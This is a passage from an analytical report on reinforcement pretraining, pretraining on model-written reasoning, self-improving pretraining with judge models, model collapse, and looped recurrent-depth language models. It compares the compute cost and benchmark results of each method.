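Most of the experiments started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model. Although RLP could reward every position, Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose one random token in each document and sampled 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for it. In their shorter runs, which had 200 steps of 512 documents, the model processed 170 million tokens but received rewards for only about 100,000 of them.

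These runs provide the best evidence for any of the three methods, because one baseline used roughly equal compute. If every thought ran to full length, RLP would generate about 3.4 billion tokens, and generating and training on them would take 2.7 × 10¹⁰ × N FLOP. The baseline continued ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10¹⁰ × N FLOP. RLP must also process the documents, so its full total is closer to the baseline's. On a set of mathematics and science tests, the starting model averaged 34.2%, the baseline 38.0% and RLP 43.4%. RLP on ordinary web pages reached 42.1%, so the gain didn't depend on text full of worked problems.

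The lead of 5.3 points is well above the apparent noise, but continued pretraining was an easy baseline to beat. Qwen3 had already trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, so another 6 billion added only about 0.02%. A comparison with the same compute spent on conventional RL would better test whether ordinary text is a good source of questions.

Thoughts also had to be long for RLP to help. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average score was 11.5%, far below the starting model's. The score exceeded the starting model's only when the limit reached 1,024 tokens, and it levelled off at about 42% from 2,048. A likely reason for the low scores is that training with a short limit also taught the model to write short answers on the tests, which left too little space for reasoning. If so, much of RLP's benefit may come from teaching the model to use more inference, as with the reasoning models that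 Ord analysed.

### RLPT: a reward for the next sentence

Text usually has many reasonable continuations, but an exact-match reward treats all but one as wrong. Suppose the next word is "examples" 40% of the time, "steps" 30% and "methods" 30%. Under Dong and colleagues' reward, the best strategy is to always answer "examples". Ordinary pretraining and RLP instead use log-probabilities, so the best strategy is to give each word its true probability.

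Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. Their method, RLPT, rewards a prediction if another language model judges that it means the same as the real text. The model being trained reasons, then predicts the next sentence or fills in a missing one from the text on both sides. The first version of the reward rule was too strict because sentences varied in how much they contained, from a single formula to the whole solution to a subproblem. Li and colleagues then let a prediction cover several sentences, as long as it matched the start of the text that followed. The model's responses grew longer, and its mathematics scores improved.

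The text came from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, plus curated mathematics questions and answers. RLPT started from pretrained Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning had taught them to follow instructions. For each prediction, the model wrote eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens. With 512 predictions per step, each weight update required generating up to 34 million tokens.

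After RLPT, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME. The baseline was the fine-tuned model before RLPT, without extra training to match RLPT's compute. Some of the other gains are also hard to interpret. The Llama model rose from 16.7% to 28.3% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options scores 25%, so it may mostly have learned to give answers in a form that the test accepts.

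Li and colleagues found that scores improved along a smooth curve as training continued, and Dong and colleagues found the same for the accuracy of next-token predictions. But Dong and colleagues fitted a curve with three free parameters to six points that covered only a twelvefold range of compute. That is too little data to show the gains would continue at the scale of pretraining.

### How much of the lead survives post-training

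All three groups also gave their models further post-training and compared them with models that had the same post-training but no reinforcement pretraining. The table gives the reinforcement-pretrained models' lead in percentage points. The tests differ, so the leads can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Compared with | Lead before post-training | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training, 14 billion parameters | Starting model | 5.1 | 5.6 |
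| RLP, 1.7 billion | Ordinary pretraining on the same text | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, 12 billion | Ordinary pretraining on about 200 billion more tokens | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| RLPT, 4 billion (2024 AIME) | Starting model | 6.6 | 2.3 |

RLP's absolute lead shrank after post-training, by half in the smaller model and by 85% in the larger one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe its gains as compounding with post-training. The 12-billion-parameter model would apparently have gained most of what it got from RLP through ordinary post-training. The lead in the first row didn't shrink, but the later RL in that experiment used only 256 problems and hardly changed any of the models.

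The remaining leads still matter in practice, especially for the 12-billion-parameter model, which was compared with a model that had received far more compute in ordinary pretraining. The 2.3-point lead on AIME is less reliable because it amounts to less than one of the test's 30 problems.

The closest thing to an independent replication of Reinforcement Pre-Training is Hatamizadeh and colleagues' test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With about equal compute, Reinforcement Pre-Training averaged 35.7% and RLP averaged 42.9%. Reinforcement Pre-Training barely improved on the starting model's score, which suggests that it depends on a model that can already reason. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues created RLP, and may have tuned it more carefully than the competing method.

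### Why none of them began from random weights

All three methods started from models that had been through ordinary pretraining. The earliest checkpoint Hatamizadeh and colleagues used was a 12-billion-parameter model that had trained on 4 trillion of its planned 20 trillion tokens. After RLP on 1 billion tokens of text, its GSM8K score rose from 30% to 81%. The model can't have learned that much mathematics from so little text, so RLP must mainly have brought out abilities it had already gained from ordinary pretraining.

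RL could teach a model with random weights very little. If the model chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, eight guesses would include the right one at about one in 12,500 positions. At the other positions, all eight rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Even the reasoning model that Dong and colleagues started from found the right token within eight attempts at only 8.5% of positions with the prompt they used. RLP's reward can distinguish between attempts that all fail, but an untrained model's thoughts would be random strings of tokens. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same obstacle with multiplication, where RL failed if the pretrained model produced no written working to amplify.

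RL from re-initialised weights is possible with help from another model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way. A stronger model judged its continuations, and training relied on existing or rewritten text until the model's own attempts were good enough.

### How little RL learns per token

Even where RL works, each generated token may teach the model very little, Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. Once a model can predict much of the text, each new token provides only about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds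 half the time. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for an attempt of a million.

This may be another reason OpenAI's RL line was so shallow. Ord thinks it also affects breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects developers never specifically targeted, whereas RL can produce great ability in the few areas they chose. He adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded can also be worth far more than knowing the exact wording of a careless comment on a website.

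Reinforcement pretraining addresses part of this argument. Ordinary text covers far more subjects than collections of problems with checkable answers do. Thoughts about the next token can be shorter than attempts at a long task, and RLP's reward measures how much each thought helps.

Each predicted token still takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model with N parameters writes 8 thoughts of 500 tokens each before predicting one token. Generating those 4,000 tokens takes 8,000N FLOP, and training on them takes another 24,000N. Ordinary training takes 6N FLOP per token, so the same 32,000N FLOP would cover about 5,300 tokens of text.

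Writing more thoughts about a token doesn't reveal more about the text, because all eight rewards depend on the same true token, which carries only about 3 bits. In this example, the model can therefore gain at most about 3 bits for 32,000N FLOP. That is about seven times as many bits per FLOP as a 10,000-token attempt, which yields one bit for 80,000N, but ordinary pretraining can provide the same 3 bits for 6N. Rewarding every position gives the model more questions to train on but doesn't reduce the compute each one takes.

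RLP beat ordinary pretraining at equal compute, although by this measure it should have lost badly. The measure counts only information from outside the model, but a model can also learn from what it works out itself. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned from its own search, with nothing from outside except the rules of Go. Similarly, when a model tries 16 ways of thinking about a sentence, the text provides only a few bits, but the model's own computation shows which way was most useful. After 30 trillion tokens of pretraining, that may well be more valuable than a few billion more tokens of text. Early in pretraining, when the model has learned almost nothing about the world, the extra text is probably more valuable.

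### New pretraining, or RL on new questions

Reinforcement pretraining adds a thought before the prediction, along with the inference needed to write it, but using RL does not in itself distinguish it from ordinary pretraining. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a form of RL in which each attempt is one token long. Suppose the model samples a token and receives a reward of 1/p if the token is correct, where p is the probability the model gave it, and 0 otherwise. The model samples the correct token a fraction p of the time, so p and 1/p cancel, and the average update is exactly that of ordinary pretraining.

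Having the model think before it predicts changes the training objective, so the method is qualitatively new by the definition used here. It also depends on inference, since nearly all of its compute goes into thoughts that the model generates and then learns from. But in the experiments so far, it has served as a form of post-training. The models already had their knowledge of language and the world, they trained on at most a few hundred thousand predicted tokens, and much of their improvement came from learning skills earlier that later training also teaches. The present methods are best described as RL applied to a new source of questions. To count as a new way of pretraining, they would have to teach a model much of its basic knowledge, or at least make it better after full post-training than a model trained conventionally with the same compute.

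There is no clear public evidence that a developer has used any of these methods in a released flagship model, but research has continued. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pretraining to networks that do extra computation by running the same layers repeatedly instead of generating text.

The trained models also use extra compute to generate thoughts every time they are run. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tried to avoid this by training in stages, ending with RL that trained the model to predict tokens without writing thoughts. If this worked in general, thinking during training would amortise inference. The results on permutations imply that it can't work for every task, because a model that stops writing its thoughts is again limited to the depth of a single forward pass.

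## Training text written or improved by a model that reasons

In reinforcement pretraining, a model thinks about text while it trains. A developer can also have a model do the thinking in advance and write it down, then train another model on the result by ordinary next-token prediction. This uses extra inference to produce the text but leaves the training program unchanged.

### Reasoning models as a source of data

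In January 2025, four months after o1 appeared, the essayist Gwern argued that much of the point of models like it was "to generate training data for the next model", in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted. When o1 solves a problem after many wrong turns, a developer can delete them and train the successor on the clean solution. Gwern added that search raises scores quickly, but that they soon level off and then only a better model to guide the search will help. By that point, the search has produced the data to train one.

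Ord's Forethought essay, published the following month, describes a modest and an ambitious version of this idea. In the modest version, reasoning models write text for pretraining the next base model. They can generate proofs and programs until some pass a check, or draft many essays, revise them several times and keep the best. They can also grade existing documents so developers can drop the poor ones. Ord thought developers were short of good text rather than text overall, because the indexed web still held about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-class model trains on.

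The ambitious version repeats AlphaGo Zero's loop. A developer lets a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, trains a new model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, lets the new model reason in turn, and so on. Ord was unsure that this would work. He thought that progress might plateau early or require ever larger models, that the loop might need too many rounds or each round might take too long, and that the engineering problems could take years to solve.

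Gwern's successor model trains on the cleaned-up reasoning, so it can still write out reasoning when people use it. But Ord's distilled model has to answer without reasoning, so it can only do what a single pass can compute, however many rounds the loop runs.

Both proposals also need a substitute for the rules of Go, which determined who won AlphaGo Zero's games. In the experiments so far, researchers have used a capable teacher, the original text or a judging model.

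### Thoughts added to documents

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, relied on the teacher alone. They gave an open-weight reasoning model documents of up to 2,000 tokens and asked it to simulate an expert thinking through the difficult parts of each. They appended each thought, up to 8,000 tokens long, to its document and trained a student model on the combined text.

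One of their examples is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. A small model can hardly predict 890 from the words before it, so ordinary training mostly teaches it to memorise the number. In the added thought, dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and the largest possible n is 900 − 10 = 890. Each step is fairly easy to predict from the previous ones. The thought comes after the document, so it doesn't make the first 890 easier to predict, but it gives the model practice at deriving the number.

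Hard passages receive more training compute because the teacher writes longer thoughts about them. In a sample of 20,000 documents, thoughts were longest in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Documents that required advanced reasoning got about 50% more thought tokens than documents that required none. Length was only a rough guide to difficulty, since texts for experts got shorter thoughts than texts for undergraduates.

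Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from random weights, each on 100 billion tokens. The model that trained on thoughts was trained on about a third as many documents as the other, because thoughts took up the rest of its tokens. The last column gives the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Test | Documents only | Documents and thoughts | Llama 3.1 8B |
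|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.2% | 50.1% | 47.0% |
| MATH | 9.1% | 21.8% | 14.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 66.5% | 75.0% | 83.5% |
| MMLU | 26.2% | 46.7% | 57.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.3% | 26.2% | 31.8% |
| Average | 26.2% | 43.9% | 46.8% |

With thoughts, the model needed about a third as many training tokens to reach a given level of performance. Thoughts also helped in another experiment, where documents were scarce. Both models had 10 billion tokens of documents and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. The ordinary model went through the documents four times and averaged 16.6%, while the model trained with thoughts went through them once and averaged 32.6%.

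Part of the gap has little to do with reasoning. Wang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't find it in the output. With scarce documents, the ordinary model scored 12.8% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to state an answer at all. A model can easily learn to state its answers in further training, so the comparison after that training is more informative.

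Both models pretrained on 100 billion tokens were then fine-tuned on the same 350,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The model pretrained with thoughts scored 82.4% on MATH-500 and 35.2% on the 2024 AIME, while the other scored 33.8% and 1.0%. This lead grew after post-training, unlike most of the gains from reinforcement pretraining.

Thoughts also helped a model that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Wang and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 40 billion tokens, with or without thoughts, and then fine-tuned each version on the same reasoning examples. The version trained on documents alone scored 59.8% on MATH-500, the same as a version without the extra training, while the version trained with thoughts scored 72.0%. Gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had seen more reasoning in pretraining. After 100 billion tokens with thoughts,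 its score rose from 89.0% to 92.5% on MATH-500 but fell from 28.0% to 25.0% on another competition mathematics test.

### The teacher's share of the compute

The threefold saving leaves out the compute used to write the thoughts. Wang and colleagues report that generating them took about 20,000 chip-hours on A100s. Training the student took about a week on 32 MI300s, or 5,400 chip-hours. An MI300's rated speed is about four times an A100's, so by that measure writing the thoughts used nearly as much compute as training on them.

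The teacher, Qwen3-8B, was about the same size as the student. It read about 33 billion tokens of documents and wrote about 67 billion tokens of thoughts, at 2N FLOP per token, which adds a third to the student's training compute. The teacher's share is larger in chip time than in FLOP, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. Including the teacher reduces the threefold saving to about 2.3-fold in FLOP and 1.6-fold in chip time. Training on the thoughts still saves compute, and a developer can reuse them to train other models.

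These figures don't include the compute used to train the teacher. Wang and colleagues point out that their model came close to Llama 3.1 8B's average with 150 times less data. But the thoughts came from a model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, which took at least 300 times the student's training compute, so the comparison doesn't show that 100 billion tokens alone are enough to reach that level. A developer who already has such a teacher doesn't need to repeat that training.

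### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had a model reconstruct the thinking that an author had left out of a published text. They split each document into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, the model wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led the author to it.

Half the thoughts in the training text came before their chunks, so the student learned to generate a thought before writing a chunk. The rest came after, so it also learned to infer thoughts from text and could later produce them for new documents without a teacher.

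Ruan and colleagues first tested the idea with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages. Every version trained on 8 billion tokens, counting repeats, and all but the second used the same 480 million tokens of documents.

| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| The documents, repeated | 5.7% |
| New documents, without repetition | 11.2% |
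| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% |
| Thoughts paired with their own chunks | 25.4% |

GPT-4o-mini's thoughts improved TinyLlama more than 8 billion tokens of new human text did. On MATH, most of the benefit remained even when the thoughts were placed next to unrelated text, which suggests that TinyLlama gained mainly from training on the reasoning itself. Matching the thoughts to related text mattered more on GSM8K, where it raised the score from 20.2% to 33.6%.

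### Repeating the process without a teacher

Ruan and colleagues then had the student write its own thoughts, in a loop. The student reads a chunk X and writes four possible thoughts. Each thought Z gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)}{q(Z\mid X)}$$

Here p(Z) is the probability that the model would write the thought before seeing the chunk, and p(X|Z) is the probability of the chunk after that thought. Dividing by q(Z|X), the probability of writing the thought after seeing the chunk, corrects for the model proposing some thoughts more often than others. The program picks one of the four thoughts at random, with probability proportional to its weight. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trains on the documents with the chosen thoughts, then writes the thoughts for the next round.

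Suppose a textbook states that 17 × 24 = 408. The table compares two possible thoughts, with invented probabilities.

| Thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 17 × 24 step by step | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| States that the answer is 408 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0018 |

The second thought makes the text more likely, but the model would hardly ever write it without seeing the answer. If these were the only two candidates, the program would choose the first 98% of the time. The original text serves as a check, as the final score does in Go, and it works on any subject.

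With 1.92 billion tokens of documents, the student's score on MATH rose for three rounds. A fourth round brought little improvement when the model answered after seeing a few worked examples, but a clear one after fine-tuning on MATH's training problems. In the first round, Ruan and colleagues also tried one, two, four and eight thoughts per chunk. The score rose with each increase, so using more inference during training produced a better model. This gain must have a limit, because with enough samples the chosen thoughts are those the current model scores highest as explanations, and further gains require a better model.

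Another experiment used new documents in each round. Thoughts from the latest version of the student led to better results than thoughts from earlier versions, and the gap widened over the rounds. More text alone could not explain this gap, so the student's thoughts had improved.

The loop still relied partly on a teacher model. Before the first round, TinyLlama trained on 240 million tokens of documents with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, an eighth as much text as it used in the loop.

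The loop also used much more compute than the baseline, which trained on the documents alone for the same number of tokens. By a rough count, writing and weighing the thoughts in one round takes slightly more FLOP than training on them. Training restarts each round, so three rounds take about six times the baseline's compute. But the baseline had already gone through the documents about seven times, so giving it six times the compute would probably have helped very little. Using much more compute to get more from good text can therefore be worthwhile when such text is scarce.

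The extra compute is also easier to find. Training requires chips that constantly exchange data, but each document's thoughts can be generated on a different machine. Ruan and colleagues generated theirs on a mix of data-centre chips and consumer graphics cards.

### A finished model that rewrites and judges

Tan and colleagues, at Meta, also used a finished model to help pretrain a new one, but as both a rewriter and a judge. The new model, or student, reads the start of a passage and has to continue it for 128 tokens. The finished model can improve the original continuation, and it can judge the candidates, which may include the original, the rewrite and several attempts by the student (rollouts). Training then either raises the probability of the best candidate or uses online DPO to raise it relative to that of the worst. Because the rewriter leaves the start of the passage unchanged,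 the student also learns to respond well to toxic or badly written text.

This changes the objective as well as the text, because the student can receive a reward for a continuation that no document contains. It is qualitatively new pretraining by the definition used here.

In most of their experiments, Tan and colleagues continued training a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. They ran these experiments separately for quality, factuality and safety, with 16 rollouts per passage.

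| Measure | Starting model | More ordinary pretraining | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (wins against the starting model) | 50.0% | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factuality score | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety score | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged quality and factuality during training and also graded most of the final results, so the student may have partly learned to write text that this judge scores highly. The safety result is more independent because the judge during training was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On standard tests that need no judge, the quality run averaged 50.8%, compared with 46.8% after further ordinary pretraining, so the student learned more than how to score well with one judge.

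Tan and colleagues also trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model from random weights, but only for safety and with a single rollout per passage. The win rates below are against the finished Llama 2 model of the same size.

| Training target | Wins, ordinary passages | Wins, unsafe passages | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
| Rewrite | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
| Better of original and rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
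| Better of rollout and rewrite | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement in safety came from rewriting, and the improvement in quality came from the judge's choices. The last model still lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the conventionally trained model, which had far more pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that the method can start from random weights, but not whether it produces a better model after a full training run.

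Judging takes a lot of compute. In the quality run, the judge compared every pair of 16 rollouts, which makes 120 comparisons for 128 tokens of text. If it wrote only 100 tokens of reasoning per comparison, it would write about 94 tokens for every token in the continuation. Comparing all the rollouts with a single reference would take less compute, but it gave worse results. Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining. They expect it to become worthwhile as compute grows and developers run out of good text, but they did not test it against ordinary pretraining with the same total compute.

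### Thoughts before post-training

In a second set of experiments, Tan and colleagues added thoughts to the text used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. GPT-OSS-120B inserted thoughts at suitable points in web pages and mathematical text, and Llama 3 8B trained on the result by next-token prediction. Some versions then had a stage of RL in which Llama thought before continuing the text, as in RLPT, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the continuations. Finally, every version had the same RL on mathematics problems. The table gives average scores across four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions.

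| Mid-training | Before the final RL | After the final RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Original text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then RL on continuations | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Before the final RL, the model trained on text with thoughts led the one trained on the original text by 12 points, and afterward it led by 18. RL on continuations had added about 12 more points, but that gain shrank to under 4 after the final RL. In this experiment, training on text with thoughts prepared the model to learn more from later RL, while RL on continuations mostly taught it earlier what later RL would have taught anyway.

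The benefit disappeared with a stronger starting model. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0% on the same tests before mid-training, 47.4% after mid-training on the original text and 42.9% after mid-training on text with thoughts. RL on continuations then brought it back to 59.5%. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores and differ from the averages that Tan and colleagues print for this model.) Qwen3 could already reason well, and imitating another model's thoughts apparently disrupted its own way of reasoning.

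### What the student owes to its teacher

Wang and colleagues report that students can do better than the model that wrote the thoughts added to their training text. The loop that Gwern and Ord had in mind would stall if students could only absorb what a better model knows. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 73.6% on JEEBench, a set of problems from Indian engineering entrance exams, while the teacher scored 49.9%. But a similar model, also fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but trained without the added thoughts, scored 69.1%, so most of the lead over the teacher came from the fine-tuning.

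Llama 3.2 3B did better on seven of eight tests when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the thoughts instead of a 7-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 AIME, for example, it scored 17.7% instead of 11.7%. If students mainly absorbed their teacher's knowledge, the larger teacher should have been better. However, both teachers had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and even the smaller one scored 83.1% on MATH-500, higher than the student's 75.5%. The student could still have been learning DeepSeek-R1's habits of reasoning indirectly.

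Ruan and colleagues' later rounds are better evidence that a model can improve beyond what it was taught. GPT-4o-mini wrote no thoughts after the warm-up, so the third round's improvement over the first can't have come directly from GPT-4o-mini. But the scale was small and the final scores were far below GPT-4o-mini's, so the experiment could not test whether a model trained in such a loop can surpass its original teacher.

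Tan and colleagues describe a cycle in which each finished model helps to pretrain the next. In their experiments, the main teacher was about 86 times larger than the student, so the results tested help from a much stronger model more than self-improvement. A third set of experiments came closer to removing the teacher by training a model to judge its own answers. After solving a mathematics problem, the model wrote an assessment of its solution, and RL rewarded the assessment if it agreed with an automatic check of the answer. Using the model's assessments to pick one of eight solutions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 8.6 points over the average for a single solution. Using them to weight a majority vote raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points over an ordinary vote.

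Training had thus given the model part of the verifier that repeated sampling needs. Training could do this without a judging model only because mathematics has answers that a program can check.

Most of these gains still depend on the model reasoning when it is used. In all three projects' reasoning tests, the students could write out their steps before answering. TinyLlama's score on MATH fell from 25.4% to 20.3% when it had to reason in ordinary text instead of in the marked-off thoughts it had trained on, and Llama 3's thoughts grew longer during RL on continuations. Using inference during training made later inference more productive, as Gwern had proposed. None of these experiments tested Ord's ambitious version, in which the distilled model answers without reasoning.

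### Errors and lost variety

If models keep training on text written by earlier models, rare content can disappear from that text, a process called model collapse. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes a million documents for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case no later model can recover it. If each successor repeats the process, the chance that the fact has been lost rises to about 73% after five rounds.

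*Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic text brought smaller and smaller gains and eventually made the model worse. Drawing synthetic text from only a few sources also made models more fragile. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that language models can stay fluent while their factual accuracy deteriorates, which may make the damage hard to notice.

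Tan and colleagues' student model collapsed in a single run when it trained on one of its own rollouts per passage, with no judge to choose between candidates. Its win rate fell from 50% to 2%, and it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score of 99.5 was the highest in that comparison because meaningless text contains nothing harmful. Selection explains the difference between this result and another in which the same student improved after a judge chose among 16 rollouts.

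Keeping human text in the mixture is the standard remedy, since it brings rare facts back in every round. All of the thought-based methods do this, because they add thoughts to documents without replacing them. However, *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The model can still make large gains before that happens. About 70% of the tokens in Ruan and colleagues' loop were synthetic, and the model improved for several rounds. The survey concludes that developers can avoid the worst outcomes if they accumulate data carefully.

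The proof also matters less when a stronger model rewrites human text once. Ruan and colleagues found that their paraphrase baselines worked better when trained only on the paraphrases than when the originals were mixed in. Each paraphrase took its content from a human document, so the variety of the originals largely survived.

Generated text can also contain false statements, and keeping human text doesn't remove them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the teacher was given a news story about a rare bird called the pheasant pigeon and wrote that pheasants are usually flightless and that pigeons are too. Their method has no step that would catch this. Ruan and colleagues' method gives more weight to thoughts that help to predict the text. This would tend to filter out a mistake in a calculation, but a false remark that has no bearing on the next sentences can get through. Some errors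 in their early rounds disappeared in later ones.

Their loop also lowered GSM8K scores over the rounds when the model was prompted with a few examples, although the scores stayed above those of models trained on documents alone. The model's predictions of general web text got worse too, so Ruan and colleagues suspected that so much mathematical text had weakened its grasp of ordinary language. The drop in GSM8K scores disappeared after fine-tuning, so the model probably had not lost its mathematical ability.

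Developers already generate pretraining text on a large scale. Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on textbook-like material written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for generating synthetic data, cites a Hugging Face guide to producing trillions of tokens, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe for training language models. Developers of flagship models rarely disclose what share of their pretraining text is synthetic, or how many generations of models it has passed through. The number of generations matters more for collapse, and the longest loop in these experiments ran for four rounds, with a model of about 1 billion parameters.

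## Repeated layers and weight updates at use: pretraining for later computation

Adding thoughts to training text prepares a model to reason better in words, but doesn't change the network's architecture. A developer can also build a network that computes for longer without writing anything, or one that keeps learning from the task it is given.

### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model that predicts each token in three stages.

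1. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, e.
2. A block of four layers combines e with a state s, which starts as random numbers, and outputs a new state. The block then runs again on the new state, so that $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$, for as many repetitions as the user chooses.
3. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The block takes in e on every repetition because otherwise the process would not reliably settle on a result that depends on the text. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the network stores only eight.

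Those repetitions take about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. For the same compute, the model could write 16 or 17 tokens with one repetition each, which would add about the same depth. The main difference is that a written token passes only 16 bits to the next step (one of 65,536 possibilities), whereas looping passes a state vector of 5,280 numbers. Looping also needs no training examples of written reasoning, though nobody can read the intermediate states.

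### Training for a variable number of repetitions

Geiping and colleagues drew the number of repetitions at random during training, averaging 32 but occasionally using many more. The block therefore had to produce a useful state whether it ran a few times or many. To save compute, they ran the backward pass through only the last eight repetitions, which by the usual formulas roughly halves the training compute. Even so, they estimated that training took nearly as much compute as a 32-billion-parameter transformer would need on the same text, or about nine times as much as an ordinary model of this size.

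Two early runs failed. In one, the network produced the same state for every token in a sequence. In the other, it learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text no better with 32 repetitions than with one. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate solved both problems, and the final run covered about 800 billion tokens.

| Repetitions | SciQ | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | MMLU |
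|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 55.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 55.6% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 57.8% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 59.4% | 31.4% |

Geiping and colleagues also list scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, that rise from 48.7% at 16 repetitions to 65.2% at 32. But their chart shows the HellaSwag score near its peak at eight repetitions, so the listed scores probably mix two scoring methods. This may also affect some of the smaller differences in the table.

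On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the model solved none of the problems with one repetition and 35% to 42% of them with 32, depending on how strict the grading was. With one repetition, most of its scores hardly changed between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens. Nearly everything the model gained from that training therefore depended on running more repetitions at each use.

The model benefited from more repetitions when it had more to process. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 repetitions when the prompt held only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

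### Why repetitions stop helping

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, tested whether a looped model can go on benefiting from repetitions beyond those it trained with. They trained models of 140 million and 370 million parameters with an average of 2 to 12 repetitions, then ran them with up to 24. The gains levelled off near the training average. For T repetitions at use and an average of μ in training, the loss followed

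$$L(T) = L_{\text{train}} + Z\,e^{-zT/\mu}$$

L_train is the loss that the training run makes possible, and Z and z are fitted constants. More repetitions bring the model closer to L_train but never below it. Because the formula divides T by μ, a model trained with 12 repetitions needs three times as many at use as one trained with 4 to close the same share of its gap to L_train.

This resembles the effect of RL on written reasoning, where training determined how many tokens a model could use. It also weakens one theoretical advantage of looping, which is that a network could escape the limits of fixed depth by repeating its layers more times on longer problems. If repetitions stop helping near the average number used in training, the network is in practice just a deeper network with nearly fixed depth.

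### Learning when to stop

The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeat their whole stack of layers up to four times and can predict the next token after each repetition. Some tokens need less computation than others, so the models learn how many repetitions to use. A small added component, the exit gate, estimates the probability of stopping after each repetition.

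Suppose the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three repetitions. The cumulative probability of stopping is then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. If the user sets a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after two repetitions, and at 0.9 it uses all four.

During pretraining, the gate and the rest of the network together minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

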